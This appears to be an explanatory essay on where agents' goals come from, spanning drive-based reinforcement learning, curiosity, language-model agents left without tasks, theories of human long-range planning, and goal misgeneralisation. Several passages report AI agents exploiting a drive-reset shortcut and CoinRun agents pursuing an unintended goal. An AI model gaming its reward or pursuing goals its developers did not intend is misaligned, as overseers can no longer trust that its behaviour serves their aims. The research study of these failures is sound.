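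| Attempts per group | Groups with a changed lock | Expected successful groups | Chance of learning the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 99 | 96% |
| 64 | 80 | 58 | 76% |
| 256 | 20 | 20 | 25% |

The real runs showed the same pattern. At the highest switch frequency, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4, three of ten with groups of 64, and one of ten with groups of 256.

A larger budget also allowed runs to learn the switch at one of the levels where none had done so before. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues took a level where the switch appeared in one of 232 decisions and gave ten runs four times the original budget and another ten runs eight times. Fifteen of the 20 learned to switch, close to the formula's 15.1, but this is not an independent test because they fitted the formula to 400 runs that apparently included these. The results still show that the action could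 be learned despite being rare. For a switch ten times rarer still, the formula gives even odds of learning it at about 40 times the original budget.

Repeating problems also helped, because each repetition creates a new group. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the share of successful runs from one in ten to all of them. Restarting from the original model hurt because it discarded any progress. With a fixed budget split into eight fresh starts, only three of ten models learned the switch in any of them, compared with nine of ten when the whole budget went to one continuous run.

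They repeated seven of the tests under 12 changes to the training method, including different learning rates and models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. In every case, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of winning attempts or the number of different problems with a win. But the threshold changed. Lower learning rates, for instance, could double or triple the number of successful groups a run needed. The figure of 35 is therefore specific to this game and training method.

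It is less clear how far the result applies to language models trained on ordinary text, whose earlier experience nobody controls. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, single decisions from the game and told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, the final version switched 95% of the time where its original preference for the usual tool was weak and 74% where it was strong. Prior experience therefore made this model slower to switch too, although it still gave up on most tools after one failure. It could not play whole games reliably enough for RL, and won only 60% of those in which nothing had changed, mostly because it replied with actions the game did not allow.

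## Goals from drives, subgoals, other agents and curiosity

So far, someone else has nearly always supplied the agent's goal, as when a person wanted the chest open and the agent worked out how to open it. In *Where Do Goals Come From?*, Carbonell (1982) pointed out the same gap in AI research, where a planning program did nothing until a programmer gave it a goal. It then searched for a plan and became idle again, whether or not it found one. Carbonell argued that a complete model of a mind must also generate its own goals.

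### Five sources of goals

Carbonell first sorted goals by the kind of change that triggers them, such as changes in the body, in knowledge or in the outside world. That list covered nearly all goals, but it was little use for building a program because it left out the mechanisms. His second list grouped goals by the process that produces them.

| Source | How the goal arises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
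| Instrumentality | Reaching it helps the agent reach another goal | Finding out where the food is |
| Internal drives | The body needs something, or a threat appears | Eating when hungry, seeking warmth when the temperature drops |
| Social goals | The agent lives among others or learns from them | Wanting something merely because a neighbour has it, obeying the law |
| Enjoyment | The experience is pleasant in itself | Sitting in a hot tub, collecting stamps |
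| Deliberate reasoning | The agent reaches a conclusion | Choosing a career after much thought |

Different sources can produce much the same goal. A person who climbs into a hot tub and a person who looks for shelter in freezing weather both end up warm, but only the second is responding to the cold. A camper who sees a grizzly bear wants to get to safety, and so does a camper who infers from a disordered campsite that a bear may have been there.

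Carbonell proposed a goal generator that runs in the background while the planner works. It monitors the agent's internal state and surroundings, and interrupts the planner when it detects hunger, tiredness or a threat. The planner can then adopt a new goal, change the priority of its existing goals or ignore the interruption.

He did not build this generator, but he recognised that an agent with many sources of goals would have to decide which goals deserve attention. Timothy Norman (1997) worked on this problem in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, using a simulated warehouse agent. The agent has motives, such as keeping the warehouse fully stocked, which produce goals both at regular times and after unexpected changes. Each goal has an alarm, and the planner considers the goal only once the alarm passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces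 interruptions, so the agent can have any number of goals without considering them all.

### Drives as distances from a set point

Carbonell suggested treating the basic drives as black boxes. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe what could be inside. Their agent has several internal quantities, such as energy and water, each with a set point. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the distances of these quantities from their set points, the total drive is

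*D* = (*d*₁ⁿ + *d*₂ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this drive:

reward = *D* before − *D* after

The numbers *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive grows with distance. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, a single need at distance *d* from its set point produces a drive of *d*². An agent whose energy is 6 units too low has a drive of 36. A meal worth 2 units reduces the distance to 4 and the drive to 16, so the reward is 20. If the agent's energy were only 3 units too low, the reward for the same meal would be 9 − 1 = 8. At the set point, the reward would be −4, because the meal would raise the agent's energy 2 units too high.

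Suppose the agent's water is also 8 units too low. Its drive is √(6⁴ + 8⁴) ≈ 73.4. The meal reduces this to √(4⁴ + 8⁴) ≈ 66.0, so the reward for eating falls from 20 to about 7.5. Drinking two units of water instead would reduce the drive to √(6⁴ + 6⁴) ≈ 50.9, for a reward of about 22.5, so the agent does better to drink first. Experiments on animals show both effects. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, and a strong need can suppress unrelated ones, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

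Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that later rewards count for less. Without this discounting, the total reward depends only on the state of the agent's body at the start and finish. Suppose one agent with an energy deficit of 6 eats its fill at once and gains 36 points. Another starts with the same deficit but lets it grow to 10, losing 64 points, then eats its fill and gains 100. Its total is also 36. If rewards lose a tenth of their value every hour, and the second agent loses its 64 points at hour five and eats at hour nine, its total is only about 1.

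An agent that relies on stored values can learn from this reward without an explicit goal, while one that looks ahead can set its goal to whichever outcome would reduce its drive most.

Animals also learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. (Whether drives can also lead to plans that reach much further ahead is a separate question.)

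An animal has to estimate how much an outcome will help, and the estimate can be wrong. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the reward depends on the taste and feel of the water, which normally predict its effect on the body. They give the same explanation for the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy.

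### Subgoals and standing goals

A planner such as STRIPS can turn each unmet precondition into a subgoal, and one subgoal can lead to another. In Carbonell's example, a hungry agent has to get to food, which requires knowing where the food is, so it has to search or ask somebody.

Carbonell also lists instrumental goals that are not preconditions of any step. When two goals compete for the same time or money, the agent adopts a goal to resolve the conflict. When a rival could block its plan, it adopts a goal to mislead or negotiate with the rival, even if doing so does not bring it closer to its original goal.

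A state that helps with many goals can become a goal in itself. Carbonell's example is a steady income, which helps with anything that costs money. Like the maid's goal of keeping clean dishes in the cabinets, such a goal has no natural end.

An agent that plans for one task at a time will miss standing goals, such as always having the key with it. If fetching the key from the hall takes two minutes per chest, and fitting a hook to the agent's belt to carry the key takes 15, the hook wastes 13 minutes for a single chest but saves 25 minutes over 20 chests. The agent will therefore want the hook only if it considers many chests together, or expects more chests without knowing which ones.

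Learning can have a similar effect without this calculation. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes reinforcement learning agents that come to prefer certain subgoals because reaching them has often led to success.

### Goals taken from other agents

A command is the simplest way to get a goal from someone else, but people also adopt goals without being asked. Carbonell thought that some social goals, such as ambition and jealousy, appear without teaching as soon as people live together, while others, such as obeying a particular society's laws or seeking what it counts as status, have to be learned.

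Psychologists use the term "goal contagion" for taking on a goal after seeing someone else pursue it. Molinaro and Collins suggest that this saves effort, because other people's choices are evidence of what is achievable and worth having. A student whose friends are training as doctors has some reason to consider medicine before working out the salary, the cost and the chance of qualifying.

Goal contagion requires the observer to infer what the other person is trying to achieve, not just copy their movements. Someone carrying a hammer towards a chest might want its contents, or might be putting the hammer away. An observer who infers the right goal can pursue it by other means, such as opening the chest with a key.

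### Goals from surprises

Execution monitoring uses a surprise to decide whether a plan needs changing. In goal-driven autonomy, a surprise can change the goal too. As Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues (2022) explain in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, recent systems of this kind look for discrepancies, explain them and form goals in response. The full cycle has four steps:

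1. The agent predicts what its next actions will do.
2. It compares the prediction with what it observes and looks for a discrepancy.
3. It looks for an explanation.
4. It forms a goal that deals with the explanation, and decides whether to pursue this goal before its current one.

*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), a collection of workshop papers, describes a program by Robert Bobrow and colleagues that drives a simulated car through a grid of city streets with unexpected obstacles, including a patch of ice at a corner. In one version, where the driver has only its normal control loop, it begins its turn on the ice, detects that the car is not turning enough, turns the wheel further and crashes into a building.

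In the other version, a second loop checks whether actions have their predicted effects. When the car loses traction, this loop suspends the goal of following the route and prioritizes regaining control and avoiding a crash. The driver steers into the skid and brakes. It misses the turn but stops safely beyond the ice, then plans a new route. It also compares the skid with occasions when the car was under control, identifies the ice as the difference and adds it to its list of hazards. The next time it meets ice, it drives around it.

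This was a brief demonstration that did not measure how often the method works. The driver had its safety goals in the background from the start, and the surprise only gave them priority.

Cardona-Rivera and colleagues question what goal-driven autonomy adds, since ordinary planners already generate goals from unmet preconditions and choose which to pursue first. Some critics regard it as planning at several levels of abstraction. This description fits the driver well, because if its top-level goal is to arrive undamaged, turning at the icy corner is a subgoal that it can drop like any other. It fits adventure games less well, because players discover many of their quests along the way, so nobody can give a planner the full list at the start. Researchers have not yet found a general way to tell whether a problem calls for a new goal or only a new plan for the old one.

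### Curiosity and learning progress

A curious agent sets itself goals even when it needs nothing and nothing has gone wrong. Researchers call agents that choose their own goals autotelic. Such an agent can waste time repeating what it can already do or attempting the impossible. It can avoid both by practising goals it is getting better at.

If *P*ₜ(*g*) is the probability that the agent achieves goal *g* at time *t*, its learning progress over the next *k* attempts at that goal is

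LP(*g*) = *P*ₜ₊ₖ(*g*) − *P*ₜ(*g*)

The agent cannot observe its future success rate, so it uses its recent progress, *P*ₜ(*g*) − *P*ₜ₋ₖ(*g*). Many designs take the absolute value of this difference, so the agent also returns to goals it is getting worse at. In this invented example, the agent divides 80% of its practice among the goals in proportion to absolute progress and the other 20% equally.

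| Goal | Earlier success | Current success | Absolute progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5% |
| Open a chest with the key | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 65% |
| Open a chest with the hammer | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 25% |
| Open a chest painted on a wall | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

Estimating progress is hard when there are many goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model in a text world where it could pick up objects and grow plants and animals. It had 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible. For example, the agent couldn't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needed water to grow plants first. Only 0.1% of the goals, or about 25, involved growing carnivores, the hardest category.

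The agent had 500,000 attempts. If it had chosen goals at random, it would have spent about 400,000 attempts on impossible goals and 500 on carnivores. Estimating its success on each goal separately wouldn't have solved this problem, since it had only 20 attempts per goal on average. Gaven and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's success from the wording of the goal and a description of the scene, so that each attempt also updated the estimates for similar goals.

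With this method, the agent reached at least 90% success in every category. It fell short of that when it chose goals at random or tracked them one by one. A version given expert-made groups of goals, with all the impossible ones in one group, learned even faster. Learning progress is therefore a good guide if the agent can recognise which goals are alike. But this agent chose its goals from a list rather than inventing them.

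### Language models without a task

Language models can state new goals, but they do not always choose goals that help them learn. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. A surprise test followed.

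People got 40% of their recipes right during the game and 64% in the test, because they tended to work through the potions and then rehearse them. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B beat people during the game but did much worse in the test, because they had settled on potions they could already brew. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more and scored almost perfectly in the test on the six potions. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the drop in score from game to test for GPT-5 and Qwen3. The result shows that a capable model can choose goals poorly, but these models are now more than a year old, so it doesn't show that current models do.

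A newer model did more when given no task. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They ran each agent for 30 hours, resetting the island and the agent's working context every hour but keeping its notes. The agents built towers, spelled out words and tested the island's physics. One tried to put a cube on all eleven of the island's flat-topped hills in one session. Another claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, checked it, found that the cube had never really left its hand, and tried again under stricter rules.

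Cloos and colleagues then assigned these agents tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had no notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, as did two of the agents without notes. The island has only enough cubes for two such towers, but nearly all the experienced agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this method from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Self-set goals had therefore taught the agents something useful, but they had also left false beliefs in some notes. One agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted its claim that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them.

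Neither Szeider's (2025) experiment nor the earlier one on the island shows that a language model would start acting entirely by itself. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. In all three of their runs, GPT-5 and o3 gave themselves projects, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails, while Claude Opus 4.1 always wrote about its own nature. But Szeider's prompt also told the agents to choose something to explore, and the prompt in the island experiment described the agent as curious and easily bored. Both systems also ran in a loop that restarted the model whenever it stopped, which Carbonell's idle planner did not have. The consistent differences between models suggest that training influences which goals they choose.

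### Drives found by automated search

A programmer can use a search to find drives that help an agent learn, instead of designing them by hand. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether agents with such drives also resist a shortcut that was absent during the search. The agents learned to solve small grid puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. They received the normal reward for solving a puzzle, plus a drive reward based on four needs: seeing something new, picking an object up, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Each need *h* starts at 0.5, and the matching event reduces it. The total drive is the sum of *wh*² over the four needs, where *w* is the weight of a need, and the drive reward is the amount by which the agent reduces this total.

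The search adjusted the weights, how much each event reduced a need and how fast the need returned. It tried 120 sets of drives, training agents with each set on two puzzles and using the results to pick the next sets. Metoyer then tested the selected set with new agents, including on a third puzzle not used in the search. The figures are average success rates over all of training.

| Puzzle | Task reward only | With the searched drives |
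|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (used in the search) | 29% | 84% |
| UnlockPickup (used in the search) | 0.3% | 35% |
| KeyCorridor (new) | 0.4% | 46% |

The drives found by search helped, even on the new puzzle, but a hand-designed reward specific to the key and the locked door did better there, at 77%.

Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with an extra action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. Average success fell from 83% to 14%, lower than for agents with no drives.

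This may be because a single reset on the first step earns the full value of the starting drive. The four weights add up to about 2.56, so that value is 2.56 × 0.5² = 0.64. Picking up the key for the first time normally earns 0.632 × 0.5² ≈ 0.16. After a reset it earns nothing, because that need is already zero and, in the selected set, never returns during the attempt. The drives therefore no longer guide the agent towards the key and the door. Late in training, the agents used the reset action on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among the seven actions at random, so they were not using it compulsively.

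The search could not select against a weakness that never appeared in its puzzles. Similarly, a liking for sweetness served animals well as long as sweet things contained energy, so evolution did not select against the weakness that saccharin later exposed. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in the search, but this would not help with shortcuts that nobody foresees. The experiment also tested only one set of drives and one kind of shortcut.

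### Whose goals are they?

Liu and Schubert (2011), in *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, call their agent ME self-motivated because no user gives it goals. ME explores a simulated world, looks several actions ahead and chooses the course with the highest expected total reward. When it is thirsty, it may look for a drink, because drinking earns a reward of four times its level of thirst. When Liu and Schubert changed the rewards so that ME kept pursuing a single goal, it missed opportunities and earned much less reward overall.

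But a designer wrote the rule that drinking earns a reward of four times the thirst. *From Language to Drives* (2026) notes that most robots that generate goals from drives still rely on a designer for their top-level purposes. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes agents that appear to choose their own goals, though their implementation limits them. This fits Covrigaru and Lindsay's view that even a goal that looks new results from the system's initial structure and its history.

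We would normally say that a hungry person's goal of finding lunch is her own, even though she did not choose to feel hunger. If a built-in origin disqualified a goal from being the agent's own, people would own few of their goals. It is more useful to ask how far a goal depends on the agent's own state and experience, and whether the agent can revise whatever produced it.

A route planner does poorly on both counts because a user enters the destination and the planner cannot change it. ME's goals depend on its own thirst and on what it has found in its world, but it cannot change how much it values a drink. The island agents' goals depended even more on their own experience. These agents started out identical, yet one spent most of its time drawing figures with cubes while others climbed hills. The agent that cancelled its juggling record could also revise the rules it had set itself, but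 its general inclination to explore came from its prompt and training. People can sometimes go further and give up an ambition after thinking about it, though they cannot decide to stop getting hungry.

The distinction matters when correcting an agent. Replacing a route planner's destination permanently changes where it goes. Cancelling ME's trip to find a drink achieves little, because the same rule will produce the same goal the next time ME is thirsty. To prevent that, the designer has to change the rule.

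## Two accounts of how drives lead to long-range plans

A thirsty agent that looks for a drink is responding to a need it has now. People also plan for needs they don't have yet, as when someone who has just eaten a large lunch orders a cake for a party next week. A newborn has drives such as hunger, but it must acquire the knowledge and skills needed for such plans during its life. According to one account, the brain learns to predict outcomes and to value them in advance, and planning develops from this. The other account holds that people mostly copy their ways of planning from those around them.

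### From a first bite to a plan

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes developed the first account around the example of how one good bite of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, could lead somebody to order the same cake two years later. He published a full version of the account in 2022 and has revised it several times since.

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain, learns from scratch. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes build its circuits, which supply the drives. These circuits can respond to sweetness on the tongue, but they contain no concept of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake.

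The first stage is learning a world model. The cortex keeps predicting the next sensory input and corrects the model when a prediction is wrong. This learning needs no reward, because the cortex can check each prediction against the input that follows. In time the model includes concepts such as "grass", "standing up" and "me eating prinsesstårta".

In the second stage, the person takes their first bite of the cake. Taste signals go both to the cortex and to the brainstem, where innate circuits trigger salivation, hormones and other reactions. A set of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, estimates these reactions from whatever the person is thinking. The predictors had predicted a mild reaction, but the brainstem produces a strong one, and the error updates them. From then on, the thought of eating this cake is enough to make them predict something good. The most important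 of these predictions is valence, a single signal of how good a thought seems overall.

The third stage is planning. In Byrnes's account, the brain keeps and strengthens thoughts with positive valence and drops those with negative valence. Thoughts about eating cake can range from an idle wish to a possible plan, a decision, and the thought that a forkful is on its way to the mouth. Each often comes just before the next, so the predictors learn early in life that the later ones are better signs of a reward.

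Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child has found that a wish leads to a workable plan one time in four, that a plan leads to action half the time, and that action succeeds four times in five. If eating the cake is worth 10, then acting on a plan is worth 8, having a plan is worth 4 and a wish is worth 1. When the child's thoughts move from a wish to a plan, their value rises at once from 1 to 4, so the plan tends to stay in mind. Slipping back into wishing lowers the value again, so the child tends to move towards a plan and then carry it out. The child learned these proportions from other wishes, but they apply to the cake as soon as it has a value.

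### What Byrnes presents as conjecture

Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of the planning stage. He used to suggest that thoughts further along this range activate the concept of eating the cake more strongly, and he loosely compared this activation to a probability. A reader objected that vividly imagining the cake activates the concept far more than looking for a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk, even though the search is more likely to lead to cake. In January 2026, Byrnes called his earlier wording dubious and rewrote the passage. He now assumes only that something in the cortex distinguishes workable plans from fantasies, and that the predictors learn to use it.

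Byrnes says people still daydream because fantasies sometimes lead to plans, so they keep a little value, and because imagining something pleasant can itself be rewarding.

He also considers someone who feels sick while ordering a cake for next week. One predictor signals that ordering will lead to eating, and the innate circuits respond as if the food were coming now, so ordering feels unpleasant. The person may order anyway because the predicted value of the cake is high enough, or because they like to think of themselves as someone with foresight.

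### Heuristics first, a planner later

In Byrnes's account, a single experience can give a concept its value. Thane Ruthenis, in *Value Formation*, starts from an agent with many local heuristics but no explicit goals. Each heuristic responds to one part of the agent's world model by recommending an action, much like a reflex. A selection process, such as evolution or training, has made these heuristics much better than chance, but the environment is too complex for fixed responses. Ruthenis assumes that the process then adds a general planner, which can search for a way to reach any target state it is given.

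Ruthenis gives two reasons why the planner would not start with the obvious target, which is whatever the selection process rewards. First, the heuristics contain practical knowledge that the world model lacks, so an agent that bypassed them would do worse. Second, the selection process makes only changes that help immediately, and a half-built connection between the planner and the reward would not help.

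The heuristics therefore steer the planner at first. They can set the problem it solves, restrict the plans it considers or override it. For example, pain can make a person think only about how to stop it, fear can keep some plans from coming to mind, and a sudden threat can make a person jump back before they have finished thinking.

The planner gradually works out what the heuristics achieve. It imagines situations, checks what action each heuristic would prompt, and infers the outcome these actions have in common. For example, a child might tend to eat any cake within reach, follow the smell of baking, and pull a parent towards the baker's window. If the child's planner notices that all three lead to cake, it can adopt cake as an explicit goal and pursue it in ways none of the heuristics cover, such as ordering one by phone.

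Ruthenis calls the merging of several goals into a more general one "value compilation". In one of his examples, a man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows concludes that he really values status, and would now happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. The result can depend on the order of events. Somebody who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but rarely meets one, may decide that they like spiders. If they later move to a country full of spiders and find that the animals frighten them, they may settle on liking spiders from a distance. If they had met live spiders from the start, they might have ended up with mixed feelings.

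This is a toy model, as Ruthenis acknowledges. It explains where a planner's goals could come from, but it assumes the planner itself.

His heuristics resemble the "shards" of shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes human values as influences on decisions. Reinforcement creates these influences, and particular contexts activate them. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. Over time, repeated reinforcement produces a friendship shard.

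Shard theory also suggests how planning could grow out of simpler actions. A baby that likes juice first learns to grab a pouch within reach, then to move around until it finds one, and then to think about where one might be. Once the baby has a world model, its juice shard favours any plan that the model predicts will lead to juice. Ruthenis expects a planner to merge many such influences into a few general goals, while shard theory emphasises that the influences depend on context.

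### Copied ways of planning

Elias Schmied doubts that long-range planning in people comes from any of these processes. In an argument written in January 2023 and published three years later, he describes such planning as a collection of separate behaviours that people learn from one another. In his view, Byrnes orders the cake because he has picked up the habit of ordering food ahead, or because he sees himself as disciplined. Schmied also likes cake but has never thought of ordering one a week in advance.

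Schmied gives the example of students near the end of school who start looking at colleges. He thinks most of them do this because it is normal at their age, although they may seem to be working towards long-term goals.

Copied routines could still work well, because culture selects among them. If people who followed a goal-directed routine succeeded more often, they gained status, and others imitated them. Schmied thinks this has gone on for thousands of years. The role of a start-up founder, for instance, now comes with a story about pursuing a goal and useful habits such as working hard and asking for help. Someone can adopt the role without working out why each habit helps.

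Schmied also appeals to his own experience and to human irrationality. When he seems to be planning, he notices only simple responses to whatever is on his mind. This is weak evidence, because people cannot observe most of what their brains do. People's frequent failures to plan could also come from a general planner that is slow or easily distracted. Schmied's argument about delayed feedback is harder to answer.

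### How could a reward a week later teach the act of ordering?

Suppose a person had to learn by trial and error to order a cake by phone a week before it arrives. If a future reward loses 1% of its value for every minute of delay, a cake worth 10 is worth about 10⁻⁴³ at the time of the order, 10,080 minutes earlier, which is far too little to reinforce anything. With slower discounting, the brain would still have to identify the phone call as the action that mattered among the thousands of other things the person did that week. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem, and Schmied thinks the brain doesn't solve it over such long periods.

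Byrnes's mechanism avoids the delay in the reward. Placing the order makes eating cake seem more likely, so the thought gains value while the person is still on the phone. But this works only if the world model already connects ordering a cake with having it a week later. Schmied asks how the brain could learn that connection, since a brain that learns by checking its predictions would also have to wait a week to check this one.

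One answer is that a person can assemble the connection from shorter ones that are each easy to observe. A phone call puts a name on a list, the baker makes the cakes on the list, and customers collect them. The buyer can also remember the call when the cake arrives, and so connect the two events despite the week between them. Most simply, the baker can tell the customer that a cake takes a week.

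This last possibility makes other people essential to the plan, as Schmied would expect. But learning a fact from someone is different from copying a routine. A customer who knows that the cake takes a week can choose another cake when the party is in three days, or cancel the order when the host moves the date, even if they have never seen anyone do so. If they are allergic to nuts and hear that the baker has started adding them, they can stop ordering without tasting the cake again. As in the devaluation test for habits, this change in behavior suggests that the value of ordering depends on the predicted outcome.

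Schmied ultimately accepts that people can imagine how a dream job would feel and then work backwards to the steps that lead there. But he thinks this ability develops out of social routines rather than starting with a general planner.

A reader tested this view against their own plan to live in the UK. They had compared visas, worked out when they had to graduate to fit in other travel, and estimated their chances from previous applications. Schmied replied that people absorb such methods because they want to be diligent or clever. That could explain why they knew the methods, but not how the reader combined them in a case that nobody had demonstrated.

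### Approval as an immediate reward

Byrnes has since given other people's approval a larger role in his account. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) considers an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor 15 years later. The student has never been a doctor, so no past reward could have reinforced this plan. Byrnes argues that something must motivate the student now, and that it is almost always approval. He proposes that people receive an innate reward when others seem pleased with them, or when they imagine others would be. Similarly, somebody who saves for three months to buy a car feels proud from the start and may tell friends about their progress.

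This brings Byrnes closer to Schmied, but approval can make a plan attractive without supplying its steps. Byrnes also suggests that sociopaths, who arguably lack this reward, may be more inclined than other people to plan purely for the consequences. If he is right, people can plan without the reward. He supports his account with everyday examples, and experiments support only part of it. By the age of five, children share more and steal less when other children are watching, so they care about their reputation, but this doesn't show that approval sustains plans lasting years.

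Culture may also influence what people plan for more than how they plan. Rigoli (2025) proposes in *Cultural Incentive Learning* that a society's structure affects its members' values through how they learn what to value. On this view, the student could get the goal of becoming a doctor from their society but work out their own route to it.

### One general ability or many routines

The accounts differ in what they imply about people who want something new.

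| Account | Source of long-range planning | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A world model and learned values for predicted outcomes | People can plan for a new desire at once, using anything they know about how to satisfy it |
| Ruthenis | A general planner that heuristics steer at first | One ability serves every goal, but the goals depend on early heuristics and the order of experience |
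| Shard theory | Reinforced actions that a world model extends | People can plan for many things, but what they plan for depends on the context |
| Schmied | Routines that people copy from others | People plan well only where they have learned suitable routines, and an equally clever animal with less social reward would never plan in general |

Schmied's view is similar to one in academic psychology. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2018) argues that cultural evolution, not genetic evolution, has shaped distinctively human abilities such as imitation, mind reading and language. On this account, children build these abilities with general learning mechanisms and information from the people around them. If culture can produce language, it could also produce methods of planning. But those methods could be general, as language is, so a cultural origin would not by itself make planning a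 set of separate routines.

Studies suggest that children learning a practical skill imitate closely at first, then copy less and innovate more as they gain experience, whereas children learning a social convention go on copying closely. Schmied's account would fit long-range planning better if children treated such planning like a convention. In forager societies, older people tell stories to younger ones, and some researchers think this second-hand experience helps children imagine future situations. If so, storytelling could fit both accounts, since stories would supply material for a world model as well as routines to copy.

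At least some parts of a world model do not require culture. Some psychologists think infants learn that hidden objects still exist by growing up among adults who take this for granted. Byrnes objects that adults in every culture take it for granted, so the idea can't be tested by comparing cultures. Chicks that have never met another animal also behave as if hidden objects still exist. This evidence concerns prediction and doesn't show whether planning requires culture.

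Agents can also learn to plan without anyone to imitate, as the Sokoban networks did. Schmied agrees that a person alone with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would improve. He attributes the improvement to rapid feedback, so the most relevant evidence would come from animals that prepare for a distant event without others to copy.

Some birds come close to planning for future needs. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues taught western scrub-jays that they would get breakfast in one compartment of their cage but not in another. One evening the birds unexpectedly received nuts that they could store, and they put more of them in the compartment without breakfast. They had never been rewarded for storing food there. However, scrub-jays store food by instinct, so they may look ahead in this way only with food.

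In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans sometimes kept a tool overnight to get food the next day. A food-storing instinct is a less likely explanation here, but the apes had already learned to get food with the tool, so they may have kept it just because they valued it. Neither experiment covers a week or tests whether an animal can plan for an unfamiliar goal. Researchers could test this in children by telling them that something takes several days to arrive, without showing them how to order it in advance, and then giving them a new reason to want it.

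## How training selects an AI system's goals

In reinforcement learning, developers reward only an AI system's behaviour. Systems with different goals can behave the same way and so receive the same reward. Developers can therefore reward exactly the behaviour they want and still end up with a system that pursues a goal they didn't intend.

### A coin that was always on the right

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through levels to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was somewhere else. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not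 intend.

CoinRun rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, so the reward was not at fault. But on every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same moves and the same reward, so training did not favour either goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares this with a medical program that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture, which was enough to get many of the answers right.

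### Simpler policies first

If two goals earn the same reward, a network may learn whichever is simpler to represent. It may even learn the simpler goal when that goal earns slightly less, at least for a while. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, observed this in a game where a mouse looks for cheese on an open 11 × 11 grid. Reaching the cheese ends the game and earns a reward, which is smaller the longer the mouse takes. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some games and in a random place in the others.

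The researchers trained 25 agents with the cheese placed at random in 60% of games. The agents typically went through three stages:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, choosing one that passes through the cheese if it can.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

The agents spent a long time in each stage and moved between stages quite suddenly. If a developer stopped training in the second stage and tested the mouse only with cheese in the corner, they would see perfect behaviour and might conclude that the mouse was looking for cheese.

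Elliott and colleagues measured the complexity of each policy by its local learning coefficient, which is higher when the network's weights must be set more precisely for the policy to work as well as it does. When the coefficient is low, many nearby settings work about equally well. The estimates averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

They also explain why a learner might stay with a simple policy for so long. A policy's regret, *G*, is the difference between the reward it earns on average and the highest average reward possible. For an idealised learner that uses Bayesian inference, they prove that after many games, *n*, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of approximately

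*nG* + λ ln *n*

where λ is the policy's complexity. Since *n* grows much faster than its logarithm, regret eventually matters more than complexity.

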